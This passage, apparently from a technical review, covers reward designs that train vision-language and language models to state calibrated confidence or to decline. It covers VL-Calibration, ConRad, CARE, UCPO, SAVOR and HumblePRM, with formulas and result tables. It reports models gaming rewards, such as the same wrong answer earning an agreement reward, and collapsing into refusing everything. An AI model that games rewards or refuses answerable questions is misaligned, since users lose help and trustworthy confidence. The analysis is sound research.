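The harmonic mean stays close to the lower value. With a visual confidence of 0.1 and a reasoning confidence of 0.9, the harmonic mean is 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.50. In the researchers' tests with a 4-billion-parameter model, the harmonic mean gave an ECE of 0.098, compared with 0.107 for the geometric mean, 0.121 for the lower of the two values and 0.145 for the ordinary average.

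The probability that the model reads an image correctly should be multiplied by the probability that it then reasons correctly, rather than combined with it in a harmonic mean. If the model reads 90% of images correctly and reasons correctly from 90% of those, it gets about 81% of the answers right, ignoring lucky guesses, but the harmonic mean of 0.9 and 0.9 is 0.9. The harmonic mean is never below the lower of the two values, so it is never below their product. Training can still make the harmonic mean match accuracy, but then the two confidence values can't both be calibrated probabilities.

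Writing $o$ for 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the reward is

$$R = o - 2\,(c-o)^2 - 0.4\,(c_{\text{vis}} - t)^2,$$

where $t$ is a target for the visual confidence. The first two terms are RLCR with a doubled Brier penalty, under which giving up pays better than trying when the chance of success is below 0.5. The model didn't learn to give up, and its accuracy rose. One possible reason is that the model already answered about 62% of such training questions correctly at the start, so giving up would usually have paid less than trying.

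### How the visual target works

The visual target needs some measure of whether the model read the image correctly, but the training data contain no labels for this. The researchers estimate it from two quantities:

- **Sensitivity to masking.** They hide 80% of the image in random patches and measure how much the model's probabilities for the words of its description change. A large change suggests that the description depends on the image, not on what such images usually contain. The measure is an average KL divergence, $D$, which is zero when the probabilities don't change.
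- **Token entropy.** They measure how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words in the description. A low average entropy, $H$, means that the model had little doubt about what to write.

The raw score is $S = \ln D - \ln H$, with a small constant added to $D$ and $H$ to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The score is high when the description depends strongly on the image and the model's uncertainty about its wording is low.

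To check the score, the researchers had a Gemini model judge 1,500 image descriptions. The score separated correct descriptions from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.746, so it is a useful but rough guide. The score should be low for a picture too blurred to use, because masking such a picture changes little. But a model that describes a viola as a violin may depend heavily on the image and be highly confident in its words. The wrong description would then score high, so the target offers little protection against look-alikes from unknown classes.

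### A target that depends on the rest of the batch

The raw score has no natural scale, so the researchers subtract the training batch's average score, divide by the standard deviation, and apply a sigmoid to get a target between 0 and 1. The same description can therefore get a different target in a different batch.

Suppose three clear images have raw scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0, and three foggy ones have 0.5, 0.0 and −0.5.

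| Image | Raw score | Target, separate batches | Target, one mixed batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 1 | 2.0 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Clear 2 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Clear 3 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Foggy 1 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| Foggy 2 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Foggy 3 | −0.5 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

When clear and foggy images are in separate batches, they get exactly the same targets. Mixing them restores the difference. With large random batches, such as the batches of 256 questions used here, the average changes little from one batch to the next, so the order of the targets is fairly stable.

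The level of the targets is still arbitrary, because they average about 0.5 in a batch whether the model reads 50% or 95% of the images correctly. If training improved the model's reading of every image equally, the targets wouldn't rise.

The visual term can also conflict with the rest of the reward. If the target for visual confidence is 0.5 and the model meets it, the combined confidence, which is a harmonic mean, can't exceed 0.67, even with a reasoning confidence of 1. A model with a 0.9 chance of being right must therefore either state a visual confidence above the target or understate its confidence in its answer. The Brier term has five times the weight of the visual term, so the combined confidence probably stays close to accuracy.

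An absolute target requires a way to check the description. *SAVOR* (2026) combines a Brier penalty for the answer with a penalty for high confidence in visual claims that the available evidence doesn't support. The evidence includes annotations, object tags and text recognised in the image. This target means the same thing in every batch, but it depends on how much of each image the evidence covers.

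### Results of VL-Calibration

The researchers trained on 12,000 visual reasoning questions and tested on 13 benchmarks, most of them in mathematics. The table gives averages for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. RLCR was the strongest existing method they retrained for comparison, and the rows below it are versions of their own method.

| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
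| Untrained | 0.516 | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| RLCR | 0.704 | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Two confidences, no visual target | 0.701 | 0.682 | 0.164 |
| Target from entropy only | 0.688 | 0.723 | 0.119 |
| Target from masking only | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.124 |
| Target from both | 0.715 | 0.751 | 0.121 |
| Full method | 0.727 | 0.763 | 0.098 |

Asking for two confidences made almost no difference by itself. The visual target accounted for most of the improvement in ECE, and combining masking with entropy mainly helped separate right answers from wrong ones. The full method also adjusts the training signal for individual words by up to 10%. When a rollout does worse than the others in its group, the method more heavily penalizes words in the description that have low visual scores.

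The 8B model's ECE was 0.401 before training, 0.171 with RLCR and 0.071 with the full method. The gains varied between benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, a difficult set of questions from many academic subjects, the 4B model's ECE was 0.335, compared with 0.340 for the best existing method.

In a separate test, the researchers removed the images from a set of maths questions but kept the text. Without the image, the untrained 4B model had a mean confidence of 0.70, and RLCR lowered this to 0.53. The full method lowered it to 0.22, compared with 0.83 when the image was present. The model had not seen questions with missing images during reinforcement learning, so this is good evidence that it learned to take some account of the image. A missing image is an easy case, though, because nothing in the input can mislead the model.

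### Wrong images and wrong descriptions

*Separating Capability from Confidence* includes a harder test. The researchers retrained two small models with VL-Calibration's method on SLAKE, a set of questions about medical images. They then replaced each test image with another real one that changed the answer to the question, and kept only the cases where the model was right about the first image and wrong about the second. They measured the share of these cases in which confidence fell, counting ties as half, so a score of 0.5 means confidence did not respond to the change.

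The score was 0.553 for Qwen3-VL-2B and 0.608 for MedGemma 1.5, a medical model with 4 billion parameters. RLCR scored 0.533 and 0.527, respectively, partly because its models gave only two different confidence values on this test, which produced ties. Even so, with both methods, confidence changed little when a normal-looking image led the model to a wrong answer.

Confidence also became less informative on other collections. For the two models trained with VL-Calibration's method, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.851 on SLAKE, but the averages on six other medical collections were 0.633 and 0.661. Some of these six contain quite different images, such as microscope slides, so the results don't show how much of the drop comes from a new hospital alone.

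In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model's confidence depends on its own description of the image. They replaced the description with a different one and left the image, the reasoning and the answer unchanged. Confidence stayed nearly the same in about 40% of cases for the untrained 4B model, but in 82–90% of cases after training with VL-Calibration's method. The increase was smaller for the 8B model, from 64–73% to 70–79%.

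They also compared correct text with versions containing one error in the description, the reasoning or the answer. Averaged over the three kinds of error, the 8B model's confidence was 0.084 higher for the correct text before training and 0.065 higher after. Errors in the description had the least effect. Hiding everything the trained 8B model had written raised its confidence by an average of 0.018.

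These results don't show that the model's confidence in its answers is miscalibrated. In the tests with a false visual detail, the model could still see the image and its answer was still right, so its confidence in the answer didn't have to fall much. But visual confidence is supposed to rate the description, so it should fall when the description is wrong. Yang and colleagues point out that a model can have a low ECE by learning how often it succeeds at each level of difficulty, without checking the particular image.

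### Confidence in each sentence of a radiology report

A radiology report contains many claims about one image, and a single confidence score doesn't show which ones the doctor should check. In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) trained MedGemma to state a confidence after each sentence about a chest X-ray. They call the method ConRad.

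For $n$ sentences, where $c_i$ is the confidence in sentence $i$ and $o_i$ is 1 if the sentence is correct and 0 if not, the reward is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[o_i \ln c_i + (1-o_i)\ln(1-c_i)\bigr].$$

As in *Rewarding Doubt*, the reward is the log score, and training changes only how the model states its confidence. A language model judges a sentence correct if the radiologist's report supports it. The reward therefore connects confidence to the image only through what the radiologist wrote.

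The X-rays came from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a hospital in Boston. Training lowered the sentence-level ECE from 0.438 to 0.239 and raised AUROC from 0.558 to 0.633. A version that states one confidence for the whole report had a lower ECE, 0.106. Part of the difference may come from averaging the reward over all the sentences, which makes it hard for the model to learn which confidence was wrong.

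Confidence was still too high at the top of the scale. Radiologists' reports supported 42% of all sentences, 56% of those with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10, and 64% of the 53 sentences with a confidence of 10. A doctor could use the scores to decide which sentences to check first, but would still need to check all of them.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested the method, without further training, on IU-Xray, a collection of images from other hospitals, in Indiana. ECE was 0.034, compared with 0.310 for the original model. This is encouraging, but the method's ECE was lower than on the Boston images, which is unusual after a shift to new data. The original model's ECE was also lower in Indiana, so the model may have been right more often there. The paper doesn't report how well confidence separated correct outputs from incorrect ones on IU-Xray.

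The study did not test the model on conditions missing from the training reports. Such conditions could be especially hard to catch with sentence-level confidence. If the model doesn't recognise a disease and leaves it out of the report, no sentence about it can receive a low confidence, just as an object detector gives no confidence for an object it misses.

### Medical questions and the CARE reward

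*CARE* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to answer questions about medical images. It measures the model's confidence, $C$, as the average probability of the words in the answer, so the model doesn't state a number. For questions with a definite answer, the confidence part of the reward is $C$ if the answer is right and $-0.5\,C$ if it is wrong.

If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

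$$pC - 0.5\,(1-p)\,C = (1.5p - 0.5)\,C.$$

The expected reward rises with $C$ whenever $p$ is above one third, so the best confidence is 1 for an answer with a 40% chance of being right and also for one with a 95% chance. The reward is therefore not proper, and changing the size of the penalty would only move the value of $p$ at which the best confidence jumps from 0 to 1.

CARE had a lower ECE than the six other medical models on all three benchmarks. But it was also the most accurate, and higher accuracy lowers the ECE of a model that is always very confident. The last column shows what CARE's ECE would have been if it had given every answer a confidence of 1.

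| Benchmark | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if confidence were always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 0.767 | 0.202 | 0.233 |
| SLAKE | 0.873 | 0.115 | 0.127 |
| PathVQA | 0.689 | 0.290 | 0.311 |

The actual ECE was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower. Du and colleagues report that confidence rose during training and argue that the lower ECE shows that it matched accuracy more closely. The table suggests that most of the improvement came from the model answering more questions correctly, while confidence stayed close to 1.

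The three benchmarks cover radiology and pathology, but the study didn't test transfer to a held-out hospital or to conditions the model hadn't learned. The reward gives little reason to expect caution in either case, since it favours full confidence in any answer with more than a one-in-three chance of being right.

*Just how sure are you?* (2026) presents another medical method, which combines a Brier-based loss (a proper score) with a loss that compares confidence across altered versions of the image and the text. The method also limits how far training can change the answers. With MedGemma, it did better on average than all the methods it was compared with, including under distribution shift. The researchers call for a single loss that would produce these properties without separate corrective terms.

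## Rewards for declining to answer

A model trained with a confidence reward still gives an answer, even when its stated confidence is low. In medicine or driving, it may be safer for the model to decline. The reward for declining has to be set carefully, because the model will guess if the reward is too small and stop attempting to answer if it is too large.

### The threshold quiz

Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so guessing can only help. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and scoring the response as follows:

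- A right answer earns 1.
- "I don't know" earns 0.
- A wrong answer earns $-t/(1-t)$.

If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for giving it is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so the model does better by declining below the threshold. The model loses 1 point for a mistake at $t = 0.5$ and 9 points at $t = 0.9$.

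| Chance of being right | Expected score at $t=0.5$ | Expected score at $t=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.2 | −5.0 |
| 0.70 | 0.4 | −2.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

A model with a 70% chance of being right should answer at the first threshold and decline at the second. (The preprint also lists a penalty of 2 for $t = 0.75$, but the formula gives 3.) This is the rule for handing over a driving or medical decision, with $t$ in place of $1-a/L$.

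Kalai and colleagues want the question to state the threshold because a hidden penalty favours whichever model happens to have the right level of caution. If the question states the threshold, one model can do best at every threshold. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), argues that models will need to decline some questions however clean their training data are, because facts that rarely appear in those data lead to unavoidable errors.

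### Averaging over thresholds

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first used the quiz directly as a reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems with GRPO and put a random threshold in each prompt. The model declined about equally often whatever the threshold, and it declined too often even at $t = 0$, where a wrong guess carries no penalty.

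GRPO's normalization may be partly responsible. At $t = 0.99$, the penalty for a mistake is 99 points. If a group contains one right answer, one "I don't know" and one mistake, their advantages are 0.72, 0.70 and −1.41, so training reinforces declining almost as strongly as answering correctly.

Their second method has the model always answer and state a confidence $c$. A separate rule then withholds the answer if $c$ is below the user's threshold. To get a reward for $c$, Wu and colleagues average the quiz over all thresholds from 0 to 1. They first rescale it so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and declining $2t-1$, which leaves the best choice at each threshold unchanged. A model that states $c$ answers at every threshold up to $c$ and declines at the rest, so its average reward is

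$$\text{right: } c + \int_c^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2, \qquad \text{wrong: } -c + \int_c^1 (2t-1)\,dt = -c^2.$$

This is exactly the RLCR reward, which favours honest confidence, so one trained model can serve users with any threshold.

Without the rescaling, the average is the Brier-log hybrid, which is harsher on overconfidence because the original quiz penalizes mistakes at high thresholds so heavily. Tan and colleagues prove that if every threshold has positive weight and the average is finite, the resulting reward passes their test for hacking.

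The table gives results on 100 very hard maths problems and on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions unlike the training data. The ECE is a smoothed version without bins. The confidence in the last row comes from the critic, a network that the training algorithm PPO uses to predict the reward.

| Confidence from | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | Accuracy, SimpleQA | ECE, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
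| Untrained model | 0.291 | 0.632 | 0.062 | 0.821 |
| Averaged quiz | 0.395 | 0.177 | 0.058 | 0.459 |
| PPO critic | 0.387 | 0.061 | 0.031 | 0.665 |

Training only for correctness gave an accuracy of 0.361 and an ECE of 0.560 on the maths problems, so the averaged quiz greatly improved calibration there without reducing accuracy. The critic was better calibrated on maths but transferred worse.

Wu and colleagues describe the model's calibration on SimpleQA as on a par with that of much larger models, including Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its ECE is close to Gemini's 0.451 but well above Grok-4's 0.307. The calibration is also poor in absolute terms. The model's Brier score was 0.341, worse than the 0.058 it would have scored by always stating a confidence of 0. Even with a confidence threshold of 0.5 for answering, it would have given wrong answers to at least 40% of the questions.

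### A fixed bonus for "uncertain"

A simpler scheme gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed bonus, such as 0.5, for "uncertain". Declining has a higher expected reward than answering whenever the chance of being right is below the bonus. Apart from a change of scale, this is the threshold quiz with $t$ equal to the bonus.

In *UCPO*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested bonuses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on text questions. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems with a bonus of 0.5 or 0.8, the share of "uncertain" responses rose to 100%. Qwen3-8B, which is much better at maths, hardly ever declined to answer the same problems.

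The group comparison in GRPO helps to explain the collapse. Suppose the bonus is 0.8 and a hard question gets one right answer, four wrong ones and three "uncertain" responses. The mean reward is 0.425. The right answer scores 0.575 above the mean, while each "uncertain" response scores 0.375 above it, for a total of 1.125. Training therefore pushes the model towards declining about twice as strongly as towards the right answer. As the model declines more, it produces fewer right answers to learn from.

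Zeng and colleagues also object that the comparison discourages declining on easy questions. Their formula implies that this happens exactly when the accuracy of the answers given exceeds the bonus, and answering would then score higher on the quiz too. The collapse is also less irrational than it looks, since Llama got only 19% of the maths test questions right before training, and with a bonus of 0.8 it should decline unless it is 80% sure. But that bonus is a poor choice for a model that could still improve with practice.

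UCPO changes how training compares the rollouts. It compares right and wrong answers only with each other. An "uncertain" response then gets the advantage of a right answer multiplied by

$$\gamma = \frac{P_w}{P_u+P_w}\,(1-P_u) \;-\; \frac{P_r}{P_r+P_w}\,P_u,$$

where $P_r$, $P_w$ and $P_u$ are the shares of right, wrong and "uncertain" rollouts in the group. The first term favours declining when many answers are wrong. The second opposes it when declining is already common and the remaining answers are often right. For the hard question above, $\gamma$ is 0.28. If the group instead had one right answer, one wrong one and six "uncertain" responses, $\gamma$ would be −0.34, and training would make declining less likely.

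This prevents the collapse, but it doesn't give a clear rule for when to decline. If half the answers to a question are right, $\gamma$ reaches zero when the model declines 44% of the time. If 90% are right, it reaches zero at 22%, and if 10% are right, at 72%. These figures leave out adjustments that UCPO makes for small groups. The reward pushes the model to decline an easy question about a fifth of the time, whereas under the quiz with $t = 0.5$ it should always answer that question.

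Here are the results for Llama. The general questions are multiple-choice, and F1 also counts declined questions against the model.

| Training | Accuracy when answering, maths | F1, maths | Accuracy when answering, general | F1, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | 0.191 | 43.9% | 0.439 |
| Correctness reward | 20.1% | 0.201 | 49.3% | 0.493 |
| Bonus of 0.2 | 18.0% | 0.133 | 51.0% | 0.510 |
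| Bonus of 0.5 | 24.9% | 0.090 | 56.6% | 0.453 |
| Bonus of 0.8 | 22.1% | 0.043 | 55.7% | 0.447 |
| UCPO | 28.5% | 0.227 | 58.6% | 0.431 |

UCPO made the answers more reliable in both cases, but its F1 on general questions was lower than with no training. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to lucky guesses, which a multiple-choice test counts as right and which UCPO turns into "uncertain". To check whether Qwen was declining the right questions, they gave the ones it declined to a version trained only for correctness. That version got 46% of them right, compared with 73% of all the general questions. The declined questions were therefore harder than average, but the model could have answered nearly half of them.

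They also tested questions with no determinable answer, some of them made by deleting necessary information. Such questions are the nearest text equivalent to images of an unknown class. The model trained for correctness never declined one. On average, the model declined 40% of them with a bonus of 0.5 and 61% with UCPO. About a third of UCPO's refusals in this test were on answerable questions.

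### SAVOR's abstention reward

*SAVOR*, which penalizes confidence in unsupported visual claims, also rewards a VLM for answering "I am not sure" when a question is too hard for it. The model answers each training question eight times. If fewer than 40% of those answers are right, the question counts as uncertain and declining earns a reward of 0.5. Otherwise, declining receives a penalty of 0.3. The training questions don't need labels marking them as unanswerable, but each one needs a known right answer.

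The full reward gives this term half weight, so declining adds 0.25 on an uncertain question and subtracts 0.15 on any other. The correctness and Brier terms together give an honest attempt $p^2$ on average, which is less than 0.16 when $p$ is below 0.4. Ignoring the smaller terms, declining is therefore better on uncertain questions and trying is better on the rest. The threshold stays at 0.4 regardless of how much a mistake would harm the user.

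The rule could make declining self-reinforcing. Suppose that out of eight rollouts, four decline, three answer correctly and one answers incorrectly. If declining counts as not correct, the group's accuracy is 0.375 and the question counts as uncertain, although three of the four answers given were correct. Training would then encourage more declining.

The researchers trained two 8-billion-parameter VLMs on about 100,000 questions, mostly from standard datasets of questions about photographs. The table gives results for InternVL3-8B on the hardest version of POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture, and on HallusionBench, which includes visual illusions. RLHF-V trains on preferences between pairs of answers. The error rates are for the 90% of questions on which the model was most confident.

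| Training | ECE, POPE | Errors, POPE | ECE, HallusionBench | Errors, HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.175 | 12.8% | 0.192 | 18.5% |
| RLHF-V | 0.258 | 11.1% | 0.268 | 16.9% |
| GRPO without confidence terms | 0.272 | 10.8% | 0.288 | 15.7% |
| SAVOR | 0.085 | 6.2% | 0.094 | 9.4% |

The abstention reward contributed little to these figures. Without it, ECE rose only from 0.085 to 0.088, while removing the calibration term raised it to 0.268. The abstention reward mattered more on MMHal-Bench, an open-ended test in which "unknown" is often the right response. Removing it there lowered the score from 4.85 to 4.35 out of 6. These results don't measure how often the model declined to answer questions it could have answered about clear images.

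### HumblePRM and ambiguous images

Some images can be interpreted in more than one way, and no model, however skilled, could tell from the image which interpretation is right. *HumblePRM* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) gives the example of unlabelled capsules that could be vitamins or illegal drugs. If a user asks how to store them, a confident answer could be dangerous. Attaching a low confidence to the advice may not help much, because the user still receives the advice.

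Reddy and colleagues train a VLM to describe the image, judge whether the description supports a conclusion, and then answer or decline. A small reward model marks each step as right or wrong. They call the first two steps perception and calibration, but by "calibration" they mean that the judgement follows from the description. The VLM doesn't state a probability, so ECE can't be calculated.

They trained the reward model on 3,000 example responses, half of them about ambiguous images that they had generated for the purpose. In half of the examples, every step was right. A quarter misread the image but reasoned sensibly from the mistake, and the other quarter described the image accurately but drew an unwarranted conclusion. The baseline reward model was trained on the same examples but scores only the final response.

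The clear test has 1,200 questions from MSSBench about situations that are plainly safe or unsafe. The ambiguous test has 931 questions from MM-SafetyBench, chosen because three leading models all classified the image as ambiguous. On the ambiguous test, a response counts as correct only if the model declines to answer and gives the ambiguity as the reason.

| Model | Training | Correct, clear images | Correct, ambiguous images |
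|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | None | 47.4% | 48.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | Final response only | 54.7% | 48.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | HumblePRM | 54.1% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | None | 60.1% | 59.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Final response only | 62.6% | 55.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | HumblePRM | 63.2% | 63.6% |

Both kinds of training helped about equally on clear images, but only HumblePRM helped on ambiguous ones. That gain is convincing for Qwen but less so for Gemma, where it is 4.6 points over the untrained model, or about two standard errors on a test of this size. Each result comes from a single training run.

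A second analysis checked whether the models had learned to decline everything. GPT-5.4 regraded the responses, separating those that helped from those that declined because of ambiguity.

| Model | Training | Declined, ambiguous images | Declined, clear safe images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | None | 21.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | Final response only | 72.5% | 11.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | HumblePRM | 91.1% | 4.8% |
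| Gemma 4 E4B | None | 12.1% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Final response only | 28.5% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | HumblePRM | 38.8% | 1.8% |

HumblePRM again did best on ambiguous images, with few needless refusals, but the two gradings differed on much else. Untrained Gemma declined because of ambiguity in 59% of cases under the first grading and 12% under the second. Training Qwen on the final response alone made no difference on ambiguous images under the first grading, but more than tripled its refusals under the second. Reddy and colleagues warn that the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Even so, such large differences suggest that the size of the effect depends heavily on the grader's instructions, and no human graders checked the results.

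Ambiguous images also differ from unknown-class ones. A model may classify a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar object as something familiar with high confidence.

### When every rollout makes the same mistake

Some methods judge a model's uncertainty by how far its answers to the same question agree, which fails when the answers all make the same mistake. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, use this approach to train language models to label each answer "sure" or "unsure". The model answers a question ten times, and a second model groups the answers by meaning. The first model earns a point for labelling an answer "sure" if at least five of the ten answers share its meaning, and for labelling it "unsure" otherwise. On most of the text question sets not used in training, this gave a better balance of answering and declining than the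 methods they compared it with.

Suppose a VLM trained in this way has never learned what a viola is, and all ten rollouts label an image of one as a violin. Each rollout gets the point if it outputs "sure" and nothing if it outputs "unsure", so training makes "unsure" less likely.

An and Xu add a reward for correct answers because a model could otherwise earn the agreement reward by always giving the same wrong answer. The added reward discourages this, but it doesn't help with the viola. All ten answers are wrong, so none earns the extra reward, and "sure" still earns more than "unsure".

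UCPO has a similar gap for a different reason. It discards any group that doesn't contain both a right and a wrong answer. If seven rollouts give the wrong answer "violin" and one gives "uncertain", UCPO discards the group, and the one appropriate response has no effect on training. When none of the permitted answers is correct, UCPO discards every group.

SAVOR would handle that group better because it measures accuracy against known answers. The viola would count as an uncertain question, and the rollout that declined would earn the bonus. But if all eight rollouts say "violin", there is no refusal to reinforce. A Brier reward can still favor some of those rollouts over others if they state different confidences, because it penalizes "violin" at 0.6 less than "violin" at 0.9. Both rewards require violas in the training set, with labels showing that "violin" is wrong.

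### "None of these" or a guess with no confidence

Even with such labels, designers must decide what the model should say about an image from an unknown class. It could answer "none of these" with high confidence, or name the closest known class with near-zero confidence. Tan and colleagues raise the same choice for questions that lack necessary information, but do not settle it.

Suppose a test has 80 images of known classes and 20 of unknown ones. The model gets 72 of the 80 right, with a confidence of 0.90 on each, and recognizes all 20 unknown images as unfamiliar. Its scores still depend on what it says about those 20 and on how the test counts it:

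| Response to unknown images | Counted as | Accuracy | ECE | RLCR reward for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "None of these", confidence 1 | Right | 92% | 0 | 1 |
| "None of these", confidence 1 | Wrong | 72% | 0.20 | −1 |
| "None of these", confidence 1 | Not an answer | 90% of those answered | 0 | None |
| Closest known class, confidence 0 | Wrong | 72% | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy ranges from 72% to 92%, although the model's knowledge is the same in every row. Results from two papers that count these responses differently are therefore not comparable.

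The first row gives the strongest incentive to recognize unknown images, because a correct "none of these" earns as much as correctly naming a cat. The model will choose whichever answer is more likely to be right. If an image has a 0.5 chance of belonging to a known class, and the model's best guess at the class would be right 90% of the time in that case, "none of these" has a 0.50 chance of being right and the guess has a 0.45 chance. The model should therefore answer "none of these" with a confidence of 0.50, which doesn't show the user that a known class was almost as likely.

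"None of these" should earn the full reward only when a label confirms it. If the model could earn a point on any question by answering "I don't know" with a confidence of 1, it would have no reason to attempt the hard ones. "I don't know" also makes no claim about the picture, whereas "none of these" does and would be wrong for a cat hidden by fog. The quiz therefore gives "I don't know" a score of 0 and doesn't ask for a confidence.

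A guess with near-zero confidence is simpler to train, because RLCR already covers it and the list of answers stays the same. It can also be useful, since a biologist may want to know which species an unlisted bird most resembles. But it earns at most 0, so recognizing an image as new only helps the model avoid a penalty. The same low confidence could also mean the picture is unreadable. And in the capsule example, someone could act on a guess even if it is marked as doubtful.

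A model could avoid the choice by stating two numbers, the probability that none of the known answers applies and its confidence in the most likely known answer. For the image above, these would be 0.50 and 0.45. A Brier penalty on each would encourage the model to report both honestly, and the user could decide when to act, look again or call an expert. None of the rewards in this section requires a model to state both numbers.
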